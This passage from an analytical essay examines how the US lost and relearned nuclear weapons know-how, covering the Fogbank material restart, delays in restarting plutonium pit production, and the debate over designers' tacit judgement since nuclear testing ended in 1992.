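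Management does not explain the bad batches, however. A factory that opened on schedule would have run the same over-clean process and produced the same poor material in 2006, though there would still have been time to investigate. The unrecognised condition caused the failure, which delayed the Navy because the year available to investigate it had been lost. Most of the dispute over Fogbank comes from treating the condition and the lost year as rival explanations of one event.

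In its questions and answers of August 2009, NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. It said it had faced the usual challenges of setting up production of a complex material, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made the task harder. The denial is true in a narrow sense, because nobody had known the impurity's role in the first place and enough paperwork survived to reconstruct most of the process. But the reconstructed recipe was incomplete, since it yielded an unusable product, and NNSA had itself set aside two years for relearning. Its own laboratory also used the words "lost knowledge" in the title of its article. NNSA's other claim, that the new Fogbank was as good as the original or better, is easier to believe, because the factory now controls the impurity, which its predecessor left to chance.

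The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours arms control, disagreed with those who saw a decline in expertise. Its *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) argues that GAO had shown the refurbishment programmes to be "terribly mismanaged", not short of technical expertise. That goes further than the evidence, since GAO says plainly that NNSA recognised it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. The group's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), published two months later, argues more carefully that poor planning and incompetent management had "as much, if not more" to do with the trouble than an untrained workforce or old facilities. This account of the delay fits the facts well.

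Even so, some of the bad management may have been a more ordinary kind of forgetting. Y-12 had gone 30 years without a new manufacturing facility, so it was out of practice at building factories as well as at making Fogbank. GAO says this lack of recent experience made problems more likely. A contractor who had opened a similar plant five years earlier would probably have known how long it takes to certify operators, and would have settled which safety rules applied before construction was well under way. But forgetting does not explain the decisions to cut the pilot plant's funding and to give the programme manager no say over construction, which NNSA could have made differently.

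### Fogbank as an argument

The story became public while the US government was deciding whether to keep refurbishing old warheads or replace them. NNSA was promoting a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, as safer and cheaper to maintain. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written from a disarmament standpoint, recalls that Fogbank was used to argue that refurbishment could not work in the long run, because materials change and experienced people leave, so the country should design and build replacements.

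This argument has some merit. A refurbishment programme has to reproduce old materials faithfully, and any of them may, like Fogbank, depend on a condition that nobody recognised. The designers of a new warhead could choose materials that modern factories know how to make. But a new warhead would also need new processes, with their own surprises, and nobody could test the finished weapon in a nuclear explosion. GAO drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. It saw little reason to be confident that an agency that had not followed its own procedures on two refurbishments could manage a new design. Congress had already stopped funding the replacement warhead in 2008, and President Obama cancelled it the following year.

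Nuclear Watch New Mexico read the Los Alamos article as proof that restarting Fogbank had needed only "some emphasis", which understates the difficulty. Code Blue put emphasis on the problem on a large scale and still missed its deadline. A patient investigation of why the product was failing solved the problem. The group's claim that the existing programme coped in the end is better supported, since NNSA recovered the process without a new warhead design and delivered the last refurbished W76 in 2018.

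People with quite different aims used the episode to support their arguments. In the *Washington Post*, Walter Pincus presented it as an example of the weaknesses that critics had long seen in the nuclear programme, and linked it to a letter in which six senators asked for a ten-year estimate of the cost of enhancing the stockpile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the letter had much broader origins, and complained that Pincus had never said outright that NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully for more than a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) used the same news to argue that the country did not need thermonuclear weapons at all.

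Fogbank was also blamed for a delay it may not have caused. In February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76. Physics Today's *Refurbishing US nuclear warheads is now behind schedule* (2009) summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that the warhead had not been delivered and was still in pieces. The newspaper linked this to the trouble with Fogbank. Arms Control Wonk (2009) argued that the newspaper had confused two separate problems, because an NNSA spokesman had told it that the Fogbank problems were over and that the only remaining issue was a possible minor defect in another part of the warhead. Other people involved gave conflicting explanations. If the spokesman was right, an unrelated fault was blamed on lost knowledge because that explanation was already familiar.

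In March 2020, Allison Bawden, a GAO director, warned Congress that future warheads would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. In her testimony, quoted by The War Zone, she cited Fogbank as an example of how restarting production of a single material had delayed a warhead by a year. By the time she testified, NNSA had gone 27 years without making those explosives at scale, compared with 11 years between the last old batch of Fogbank and the decision to make it again.

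## Restarting plutonium core production

In 1989, the year Y-12 made the last of its original Fogbank, the United States also stopped regular production of pits, the plutonium cores of its warheads. Fogbank was back in production 19 years later, but pits have taken much longer. By late 2026 Los Alamos was making some, but nobody had publicly shown that it could make them in quantity. GAO thinks the effort to restart production is probably NNSA's largest investment so far in weapons production infrastructure. Los Alamos has made acceptable pits in two separate runs since 1989, so the know-how exists in some form. The difficulty has been moving from laboratory work to routine factory production.

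### Rocky Flats and the W88 run

From 1952 to 1989, most American plutonium pits came from the Rocky Flats Plant near Denver. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production* (2015) says the plant made up to 2,000 a year, while NNSA's *Plutonium Pit Production* gives about 1,000. The higher figure may be for a peak year and the lower for a typical one. Production ended abruptly after an FBI raid, so managers presumably had little chance to hand the work over to a successor.

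Los Alamos National Laboratory took over from Rocky Flats. It had made the first pits in 1945 but had never run a production line on that scale. In 2007 it delivered the first new pits for the stockpile in almost 20 years, for the W88 submarine missile warhead. The laboratory said at the time that the nation had "lost" the capability when Rocky Flats closed. Restoring it had required new production techniques and newly qualified materials, and the laboratory had to show without a nuclear test that the pits were good enough.

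Sources disagree about how many W88 pits Los Alamos made. The Congressional Research Service counts 29 between 2007 and 2011, while *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) gives 31 for the same years. The best evidence is a year-by-year count in the Los Alamos Study Group's *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025). The group is a local critic of the programme, but it took these figures from a Los Alamos report. The annual counts for 2007 to 2011 are 11, 6, 4, 6 and 2, which add up to 29. One more pit in 2012 brings the total to 30, so the figure of 31 remains unexplained.

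### Thirty years of targets

The same table sets official promises beside results from 1996 onwards. Together with later announcements, it gives this record:

| Set in | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 50 or 100 a year at Los Alamos by 2003 | No pits until 2007 |
| 1998 | 20 a year by 2007 | 11 in 2007, fewer in every later year |
| 2002 | First W88 pit in 2007 | Met |
| 2010 | 80 a year by 2022 | None in 2022 |
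| 2013 | 30 a year by 2021 | None in 2021 |
| 2018 | 30 at Los Alamos in 2026 | Output secret; the laboratory is working to 2028 |
| 2018 | 80 a year by 2030, from two sites | Second site not due to start until 2036 |
| 2022 | First W87-1 pit in 2023 | October 2024 |
| 2026 | 100 pits in total by December 2028 | Output secret |

The current plan dates from 2018. Los Alamos is to make 30 pits a year. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina is to make 50, in a nuclear building that an earlier project left unfinished. Congress passed a law requiring the combined 80 pits a year by 2030, but officials conceded as early as 2022 that they could not meet that deadline.

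"30 a year" has several meanings. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's summary of NNSA budget documents, the agency distinguishes between having the minimum equipment, having a 50% chance of making at least 30 cores in a given year, and having a 90% chance. As of mid-2025, the equipment for a 50% chance was due in late 2030 and the equipment for a 90% chance in late 2032. An official who promises the capability by 2028 may be promising much less than listeners assume.

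The first new pit for the W87-1, a warhead for the Air Force's planned Sentinel missile, passed its final inspection on 1 October 2024. Two months later, John Benner, the laboratory's head of weapons production, said in an interview that production for the stockpile had started (Spivey, 2024, *We have commenced war-reserve pit production*). Yet in April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that production had "just begun" (Salem, 2026, *EnergySec*). Benner may have been counting from the first pit and Wright from the start of more regular output. Wright also said the country was making pits again for the first time in decades, which overlooks the W88 run.

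The number of W87-1 pits is classified, so nobody outside the government can check the claim by Los Alamos's director, Thom Mason, that the laboratory met or exceeded all its production objectives over the past year. Mason told Salem (2026), in *Director says LANL exceeds pit production objectives*, that anyone who added up the yearly figures would know how many of the warheads exist. The W88 pits were replacements for an existing warhead, so publishing their number presumably revealed less. Los Alamos and NNSA had once told Congress to expect 10 pits in 2024 and 20 in 2025, as Gertz (2025) reported in the *Washington Times*, but NNSA had dropped the ten-pit milestone by November 2023.

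The newest target has also caused confusion. In February 2026 NNSA's head of defence programmes, David Beck, instructed the agency to "enable production of 100 pits" and reach a sustained rate of at least 60 a year. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, read the 100 as a yearly capacity. Wright, however, spoke of 100 pits in total during the current administration, and in August NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, gave the same number with a deadline of December 2028, according to Salem (2026) in *Williams*. The 100 is more likely to be a cumulative total, but that is still ambitious. Unless Los Alamos had already made about 20 pits by the time Wright testified, it would have to average more than 30 a year from then on, a rate it did not plan to reach until 2028. Williams said the work was going faster than people had thought possible, but gave no output figures.

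### Changing plans and a crowded building

Much of the lost time came from changes of plan, which would have delayed even an experienced workforce. NNSA scrapped four schemes for a pit factory in two decades, according to Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits* (2023). Weiner (2020) blames unclear justifications, budget shortfalls or both for the failure of successive plans at Los Alamos. The 1996 plan failed when geologists found that the earthquake risk at the site was much higher than planners had assumed. NNSA later broke ground on a large new plutonium building there, then shelved it in 2012. In 2017 it rejected its existing plutonium building, PF-4, as a permanent home for pit production, then reversed that decision in 2018.

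The administration asked Congress for $2.4 billion for pit production in fiscal 2027, an increase of 83%. But more money cannot easily create room in PF-4, where construction crews are replacing old equipment while technicians make pits. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that a new fire alarm system fell behind schedule partly because the pit projects needed the same space. In 2024, when installation of pit equipment was already late, NNSA reorganised the work so that the equipment most critical for making 30 pits a year goes in first. NNSA officials told GAO that the delay arose because they had put resources into finishing the first W87-1 pit, and because gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, had taken longer to buy than planned.

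Savannah River is a much larger construction project. In 2021 NNSA expected the plant to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. By the time of GAO's report the estimate was over $22 billion, and NNSA has since used $25 billion as a placeholder in its budget. The report put completion in September 2035 and the first pits in 2036, though officials warned that the date might slip further. It gives both September 2026 and September 2027 for the final design review. GAO attributes the cost increase to added requirements, a contractor that missed its targets and trouble hiring qualified design engineers. Engineers may be scarce because the country built few such plants for a long time, much as Y-12 was out of practice at building factories. As of April 2026 NNSA still had no full estimate of the two-site programme's lifetime cost, more than three years after GAO recommended one.

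### Safety rules and the people who understand them

PF-4 also has a limit on how much radioactive material it may hold, based on what a severe accident could release. The limit depends partly on how far away the nearest members of the public live, so a 2015 Congressional Research Service report listed relocating a trailer park as one option for raising output. Advice from retired pit makers would not have helped with this constraint. The report also found that nobody had rigorously calculated how much floor space or material 80 pits a year would require, even though Congress had already ordered NNSA to demonstrate that rate in 2027.

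The longest stoppage did involve a loss of specialists. In 2011 staff placed plutonium rods unsafely for a photograph, and some of the laboratory's criticality safety experts, who work to prevent an accidental chain reaction, began to leave. In 2013 NNSA shut down PF-4, and operations with larger quantities of plutonium did not resume for nearly four years. It is unclear from the sources how much of the shutdown was due to the departures. Still, a plant may need skills unrelated to shaping its product, since a pit line with all its machinists can remain shut if too few people can certify that the work is safe.

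### How much skill was missing

Benner, who was responsible for restarting the line, had worked at Los Alamos for more than 30 years and had helped put most kinds of weapon component into production. Pits were among the few exceptions, because his career fell in the production gap and, in his experience, refurbished warheads had always reused old pits. Some first-hand experience did reach Los Alamos from Rocky Flats. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory profile, Cameron Freiboth worked at Rocky Flats for 18 years and later supported pit work at Los Alamos as a contractor, but one case is not enough to tell how common such moves were.

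The W88 run helped less than the even-age calculation given earlier would suggest. By that calculation, 60% of the people who made the last of those pits in 2012 would still have been on the staff in 2024, but the run averaged only five pits a year and the shutdown followed almost immediately. In 2023 only about a dozen people in the world had trained or were training to do the final assembly, according to Exchange Monitor (2023), and some jobs in PF-4 required up to four years of training. With a team that small, a few resignations can remove a large share of the experience. Someone who began four years of training at the start of 2025 would not qualify until the deadline of December 2028.

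Benner's account of the first W87-1 pit describes how the laboratory had to relearn a good deal. Staff ran into problems of metallurgy, materials and engineering, and the laboratory drew on its wider scientific staff to solve them. Engineers also changed the design to make it easier to produce, a deliberate trade-off made after trial production had shown the benefits and drawbacks. The change delayed the first pit, mainly because the Kansas City plant needed time to make newly designed parts (Department of Energy, 2023). Benner says his staff now understand "how and why pit production works". The original Fogbank makers lacked that kind of understanding.

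Benner also gives the most useful measure of progress, which is the number of weeks a year that the pit production areas are available for work. This rose from only 19 in 2021 to about 33 by late 2024, and he said that making 30 pits a year would require 40. He credits new equipment, better processes and trained staff together, so the contribution of each can't be worked out from these figures.

The evidence suggests that lost skill made the first good pits slower and harder to produce, while buildings, equipment and policy changes account for most of the delay in making dozens of them. As the equipment is installed, training could limit production more than equipment does. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), published in July, found that NNSA had started but not finished analysing its needs for scientific and technical staff.

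Savannah River has the harder staffing problem. SRS Watch's *Difficulties of finding plutonium pit workers in New Mexico* (2023), by a group critical of the project, points out that the site has no experience of making nuclear weapons. NNSA's answer is a training centre where staff can practise without nuclear material, on equipment nearly identical to the future plant's. The centre's estimated cost rose from $370 million to more than $2 billion before NNSA relaxed some of the requirements in August 2025. Savannah River staff also support the work at Los Alamos, and Wright has urged them to learn there instead of waiting for their own plant. Collins's study of lasers supports this advice, since every laboratory that passed on the skill had first used it. Wright added that experience at Los Alamos might improve the new factory's design. But NNSA expected that design to be 90% complete in 2026,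 when Los Alamos was only starting to learn what regular production involves.

### Whether the hurry is justified

Pits deteriorate because plutonium decays, and NNSA has used this to argue for replacing them. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged in 2006 that most types would last at least 100 years. The pits in the stockpile are now roughly 37 to 48 years old. JASON nonetheless urged the government in a short 2019 letter to re-establish production "as expeditiously as possible". Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex* reported this as support for immediate construction.

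JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) summarises a new study that Congress requested. NNSA first tried to withhold the summary, then released it in August but kept back the full report. JASON found that tests since 2010 had detected some effects of ageing, but that the plutonium appeared to be ageing slowly and the changes did not call present performance into question. JASON expects updated assessments by fiscal 2030. It also recommended establishing a production capability that "may be needed" to deal with future problems, without the urgency of the 2019 letter.

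In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026), Spaulding and Asplund argue that NNSA is cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that does not exist. They argue that the study does not support making 80 pits a year, and that the land-based missile force needs no new warheads unless the government wants to put more warheads on each missile. They accept that the country could have the capability to make pits without using it for new designs.

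The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* reports that NNSA has answered such criticism by saying that law and national policy require the pits. That obliges the agency to pursue the target but does not justify the target itself. NNSA's better argument is lead time. At 80 a year, each thousand pits would take more than 12 years to replace, and the record since 1996 shows how long it can take to start production. The agency could not safely wait for old pits to fail before learning to make new ones. It also wants pits for the W87-1 whatever the condition of the existing ones, so much of the disagreement is about whether to build new warheads.

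The need to preserve skill is a good reason to keep a production line open, but a weak reason to make 80 pits a year. On a 20% learning curve, a factory making 30 pits a year would eventually need about 37% more labour per pit than one making 80, whatever the rate of forgetting. Its pits would cost more, but its workers would still know how to make them. JASON's findings justify a working line and continued research more clearly than they justify rushing to meet a 2028 deadline.

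### An alloy that came back

In November 2026 NNSA announced a restart that went much better, according to the published account. NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) says the agency had qualified Y-12 to resume making a warhead material called "binary" alloy. For two decades the country had relied on a limited supply made earlier. Experts from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which also designs warheads, evaluated the process and the finished material before NNSA approved production.

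The gap was about as long as Fogbank's and occurred at the same plant. The result may have been better because the old supply had not run out, which would have given engineers time and perhaps original material to compare with the new. Checking the process as well as the product is also a sensible precaution after Fogbank. But the announcement leaves out how Y-12 recovered the know-how, whether veterans helped, how many attempts failed and what the work cost. Agencies have good reason to present their own restarts as successes, and approval to produce does not guarantee steady output. For example, Los Alamos's first W87-1 pit passed inspection 18 months before Wright told Congress that production had "just begun".

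## Warhead design since the end of nuclear testing

Los Alamos conducted the last American nuclear test, called Divider, under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. Congress had already voted to halt testing, and American designers have since had to judge without exploding a warhead whether it would work. The weapons laboratories certify the stockpile to the government each year. To do so, their designers must decide whether a warhead that has aged for decades, or that now contains newly made parts, is still close enough to the ones that worked in Nevada.

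In warhead design, the skill at risk is judgement, which can fade without anyone noticing. Y-12 discovered the gap in its knowledge of Fogbank when batches failed. A designer who misjudges an ageing warhead gets no such warning, because nobody detonates the warhead to test it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that much of what designers know passes only from person to person. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would, in an important but qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. A government that wanted them again after a generation or two would have to reinvent them to some extent, even with detailed records. They thought a test ban could cause some of this loss even without disarmament. Their evidence came from the history of how nuclear weapons spread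 and from interviews with American designers.

### How the bomb spread

The physicists who set up Los Alamos expected designing an atomic bomb to be a small job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The physicists already understood most of the nuclear physics when the laboratory opened, but they had greatly underestimated the engineering.

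The Soviet bomb programme suggests that written knowledge alone does not make later programmes much quicker. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of an American bomb. The Soviet team decided that copying it would be safer than using their own design, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

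Britain also tried to copy the American bomb, and it took five years even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that the British design differed significantly from the original (*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument). Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed and obtained relevant computer programs, but it had no weapon by 1991, after about 15 years of work. Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981 explains some of the delay, but Iraq was also short of skilled people, whom it could not buy from a supplier.

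However, elapsed time is a poor measure of design skill. Producing the nuclear material usually took far more money and people than designing the weapon, so the Soviet Union's four years partly reflect the work of building a new industry in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that the first tests of other countries' programmes all seem to have succeeded. This is awkward for their thesis because, if design depended heavily on skills that only veterans could teach, some of those tests should have failed.

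The clearest early failures were at Livermore, the second American design laboratory, which opened in 1952. It had access to Los Alamos's documents, but relations between the two laboratories were bad and few of Livermore's staff had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests failed in 1953, and its first hydrogen bomb test a year later released less than a tenth of the expected energy. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so its failures may have resulted from trying something new. Newcomers to weapon design had to redo a great deal of engineering for themselves, but it is less clear that they needed a veteran's judgement to produce a first working weapon.

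In the 1960s, Livermore recruited three physicists for the Nth Country Experiment to test whether they could produce a credible nuclear weapon design from unclassified sources alone, as a small country might have to. The physicists had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear weapons, but they succeeded (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*).

This counts against any claim that newcomers need an apprenticeship before they can design a bomb. The paper design shows much less about whether the three physicists could have built one, because they did not have to obtain the material, train machinists or find out which of their specifications a factory could meet, and nobody tested the result. The laboratory assessing their work was still conducting nuclear tests, so it had experienced people who could tell a credible design from a bad one. After a long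 break in testing, a country might have clever newcomers but nobody qualified to assess their designs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi had already limited their thesis in ways that allow for this result. Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons are possible, which gives a new team confidence that its predecessors lacked. Some of the relevant skills survive in other industries, including nuclear power. They also could not rule out that somebody willing to take short cuts might make a crude weapon fairly quickly. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it slows rearmament, giving other countries more time to detect it. Ritchie (2023) develops this point in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

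### What designers add to the codes

The evidence that judgement matters is stronger for countries that already have sophisticated warheads and want to keep them. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed dozens of current and retired staff at Los Alamos and Livermore, mostly between 1989 and 1991. By then designers relied on "codes", computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that simulate a nuclear explosion. The underlying physics was well established, but even the fastest computers could not calculate all its consequences, so the codes were full of approximations. One interviewee thought the codes explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.

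Designers used tests to correct the codes. They did not rely on a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests, and they adjusted it where theory could not supply a value. Even then, they considered a prediction pretty good if the actual energy release was within 25% of it.

A code could also give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Most test data were totals that combined the effects of everything that had happened in a very short time, and several different models might account for the same total. Suppose a test measures 100 units of output. One model attributes 80 units to process A and 20 to process B, while another attributes 50 to each. Both match the test exactly, but if ageing then halves the contribution of process B, the first model predicts 90 units and the second predicts 75. A designer who has only the original test cannot tell which is right. One interviewee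 warned that a model could look fine in some circumstances and be completely wrong in others, without anyone knowing which.

Experienced designers said they had a feel for which parts of a code to trust and how a real warhead might depart from it. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Novices learned by working alongside senior designers, who reviewed their calculations and interpretation of experiments. Much of the work was more mundane than inventing weapons. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a part with a nick or scratch was still good enough to use.

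Few people had this experience. One interviewee estimated that the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Another put the number at about 70. If the first estimate is right, the group shrank by more than a third while the country was still testing, so the test ban alone cannot explain the loss of designers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that their interviewees had an interest in making their own judgement sound irreplaceable. A comprehensive test ban threatened the interviewees' work, and some of their statements were part of a campaign against it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also note that American designers worked on unusually demanding weapons. The military required small, light warheads, which pushed some designs close to the point where a slight change could spoil their performance, so judgement mattered more for these than it would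 for a simpler weapon.

### The fear of trusting the codes

The designers worried most about successors who would believe the codes because they had never seen them fail. This had already happened when the United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Older interviewees remembered that confidence in the calculations grew during the pause, especially as senior staff left. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected some warheads, which made many weapons in the stockpile suspect.

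The episode is better evidence than the designers' general warnings because it involved a specific error that a test exposed. It also took only three years, far too short a time for a generation to retire, so the loss of corrective feedback must have caused much of the harm by itself. Designers later told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they now understood the effects that had surprised their predecessors, but they also said the warheads of that period had been more forgiving than modern ones.

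In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff for its fiftieth anniversary to discuss its future. One predicted that far too many people would be willing to certify new or modified weapons with little or no data. Another thought people would be especially willing if the design was their own or if they wanted to please someone in Washington. The participants discussed whether the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons if it could not test them, and the record shows no dissent.

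Their fear was therefore partly about incentives. Even a designer with perfect technical judgement might approve a doubtful warhead under pressure from a superior or a schedule. While testing continued, a bad result could embarrass both the designer and the superior, so everyone had a reason to be careful. Better training can help designers recognise a doubtful calculation, but it does less to protect those who refuse to approve a warhead.

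MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a new generation to trust simulations even more than designers had in 1958, because the codes were better and the results could now appear as convincing pictures. Computer graphics may have made the problem worse, since a detailed picture of an explosion can be just as convincing when the assumptions behind it are wrong.

### How the laboratories replaced testing

The government responded to the end of testing with a programme called Science Based Stockpile Stewardship, which paid for faster computers, new experimental facilities and closer inspection of existing warheads. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes the anthropologist Joseph Masco, who described the original aim as a kind of "technological cryogenics". The programme would preserve both the bombs and their makers' knowledge at 1992 levels, to be revived in an emergency. But the staff and the warheads continued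 to age.

The laboratories gradually developed a different way of justifying their confidence. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, Laura McNamara (2006) describes how designers worked with statisticians from about 2000 to set out what they knew about a warhead, what they did not know and how much the gaps might matter. The method is called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The margin is the difference between the performance designers expect and the minimum required, and they compare it with the uncertainty in their prediction.

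Suppose a component has to deliver at least 100 units and designers expect it to deliver 130, a margin of 30. If they believe the prediction could be wrong by 10, the margin is three times the uncertainty, which looks comfortable. But if they have overlooked something and the prediction could really be wrong by 40, the ratio is only 0.75, and the component might fail. Calculating the ratio is easy, but estimating the uncertainty realistically still requires the judgement that designers feared losing.

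QMU is still better than an expert's unexplained assurance, because it requires designers to state their doubts as numbers that colleagues can dispute and successors can inspect. A 2004 Livermore publication called it a better way to certify the stockpile than testing, because it makes staff look for gaps in their understanding. That may be true of gaps they know how to look for, but QMU would not have helped with a condition like the impurity in Fogbank, which nobody had thought of as a source of uncertainty.

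Experiments can still show that parts of a simulation are wrong. In September 2025 the proton imaging facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory took a rapid series of images of a plutonium sample during an experiment, for the first time since 2007. According to the laboratory's spring 2026 magazine, the results will help validate the models that designers use. Such experiments can separate rival explanations that a full test would not have told apart, as in the example of processes A and B. But designers still have to work out how the pieces behave together. McNamara points out that engineers can test most of a warhead's non-nuclear components separately, whereas its nuclear stages have to work as integrated wholes.

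### McNamara's fieldwork

McNamara went to Los Alamos in 1997 as a doctoral student in anthropology, intending to study diversity in the workplace. She stayed six years as a participant and observer among the weapons staff. They joked that they were relics and dinosaurs, and a senior engineer with souvenirs of twenty years of tests on his office walls asked her, "how do you save a dying culture?" A commission that Congress set up to examine the problem reported that Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left.

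Her account shows that the skill of testing was spread across many more people than the few dozen designers. A complicated test could involve hundreds of people, including machinists, electricians, drillers and geologists, and could take several years to prepare. No one person understood all of it. Newcomers learned by taking part and gradually received more responsibility. People also learned from repeated tests whom to trust. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert observed that doctors and lawyers have professional examinations, but weapon designers had only ever had nuclear tests. He wondered who would now certify the experts, and later their replacements.

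The laboratories tried to preserve what these people knew through archives, filmed interviews and courses. McNamara doubted that archives could achieve much, because a document written for a test loses much of its meaning once nobody is doing that work. She watched a retired employee annotate data from a 1980s test. "This is all in my head," he said, explaining that many things could affect the quality of the measurements and that someone without test experience might not allow for them.

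She goes too far in suggesting that preserved documents are nearly useless. The retired employee's notes would probably help a careful reader, and the Fogbank team reconstructed most of a process from old records. Her argument is more convincing as a warning to managers not to expect too much from an archive, because readers need related experience to understand which details matter.

Preserving skill through practice was also politically difficult. In 1998 Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, planned to flight-test a bomb guidance system. Managers described the test as an exercise to keep engineers' skills sharp. Critics accused the laboratory of evading limits on weapon design, and it cancelled the project. The following year the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that a planned computer network of weapons knowledge would be an irresistible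 target for spies, and the laboratories never built it. Programmes to prevent forgetting can therefore conflict with arms control or secrecy, which critics may reasonably consider more important.

McNamara was more optimistic about new recruits. In the late 1990s, senior designers at Los Alamos founded a course called TITANS, which then lasted two years and required a thesis and an oral defence before experienced designers. Lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories of failed tests and unexpected successes. One young physicist told her the work had a "lore", which he was learning from two respected veterans. Stories about codes that had been wrong may be particularly useful to people with no failures of their own to remember, though hearing about a colleague's mistake teaches much less than making one.

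By 2006 she thought the weapons programmes were "remarkably healthy", and she noted that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the stockpile. She believed the community had survived because the government still wanted nuclear weapons and young scientists still found its mission worthwhile. That is a good explanation of why MacKenzie and Spinardi's more drastic outcome did not occur, since their thesis depended on there being no new generation of designers and the United States funded one.

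However, the institution's health is weaker evidence of good judgement. Generous funding and committed recruits could sustain confidence for decades even if designers were becoming worse at judging warheads. McNamara's essay also appeared as a Sandia report, so she was writing from inside the system she described. This gave her access to conversations an outsider would not have heard, but it does not show whether the certificates were right.

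### Knowing how to bargain

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi in 2007. He found that knowledge of warheads was spread over many specialties, so it would not disappear simply because a small group of designers retired. Some skills had been lost, but others had developed since 1992 as staff learned to monitor ageing warheads. Cold War designers had less reason to study ageing because they expected to replace their warheads. Younger designers were also well aware of what they lacked.

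This last finding bears directly on the fear that successors would trust the codes blindly. A designer who knows that a simulation has limits can ask for an experiment, consult a veteran or allow a larger margin. But Sims was writing 15 years after the last test. On the even-age calculation given earlier, half the staff would still have had first-hand experience, and the younger half could compare themselves with these older colleagues. Designers may find it harder to notice what they lack once none of their colleagues has that experience.

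Sims also identified what he called transactional knowledge, or knowing how to bargain between specialties, which MacKenzie and Spinardi had largely overlooked. A physicist may want a part made more precisely than a factory can manage, or want to use space that an engineer needs. Even excellent specialists may not know which of each other's demands are firm, what to offer in return, or when to take a disagreement to a manager. People learn this by designing something together under a deadline.

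Until 1992, designing and testing new warheads gave specialists constant practice in bargaining over a design. After that, they could maintain their own skills on computers and in smaller experiments without having to agree on a complete new weapon. An organisation could therefore keep experts in every field and still lose the ability to combine their work. Interviewing each expert would do little to preserve that ability, because much of it lies in how they deal with one another.

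Sims thought work on the Reliable Replacement Warhead had partly restored this knowledge. Congress provided $25 million in 2006 to study this proposed successor to the Cold War warheads. NNSA described the idea as a change from certifying what the laboratories had built to building "what we can certify". Designers would accept a less compact weapon in return for much larger margins against failure, so that they could certify it without a nuclear test. Physicists, engineers and production staff had to negotiate the design of a whole warhead again, rather as officers practise working together in a war game.

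The recovery could only be partial because the country never built the warhead. Specialists can make promises on paper that prove impossible to keep in a factory, and the project ended before production could reveal any such promises. Los Alamos had more demanding practice with the W87-1 pit, when a change meant to ease production left the laboratory waiting for new parts from Kansas City. People need to experience such consequences to bargain well the next time.

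If designing a warhead preserves skill, laboratories can always cite training as a reason to design another. The need for practice does not by itself justify building one, though, because a paper exercise keeps some of the skill and costs much less than a production programme.

### Training and recording in 2026

There can be very few designers left who learned their trade while the country was testing. Someone who finished a doctorate and joined a laboratory at 28, just before the last test in 1992, would be about 62 in 2026, and someone who had completed ten years of training by then would be about 72. On the even-age calculation, the last employee with any test experience would have retired in 2022. Some people work longer and others return as advisers, but most of those still employed were junior in 1992.

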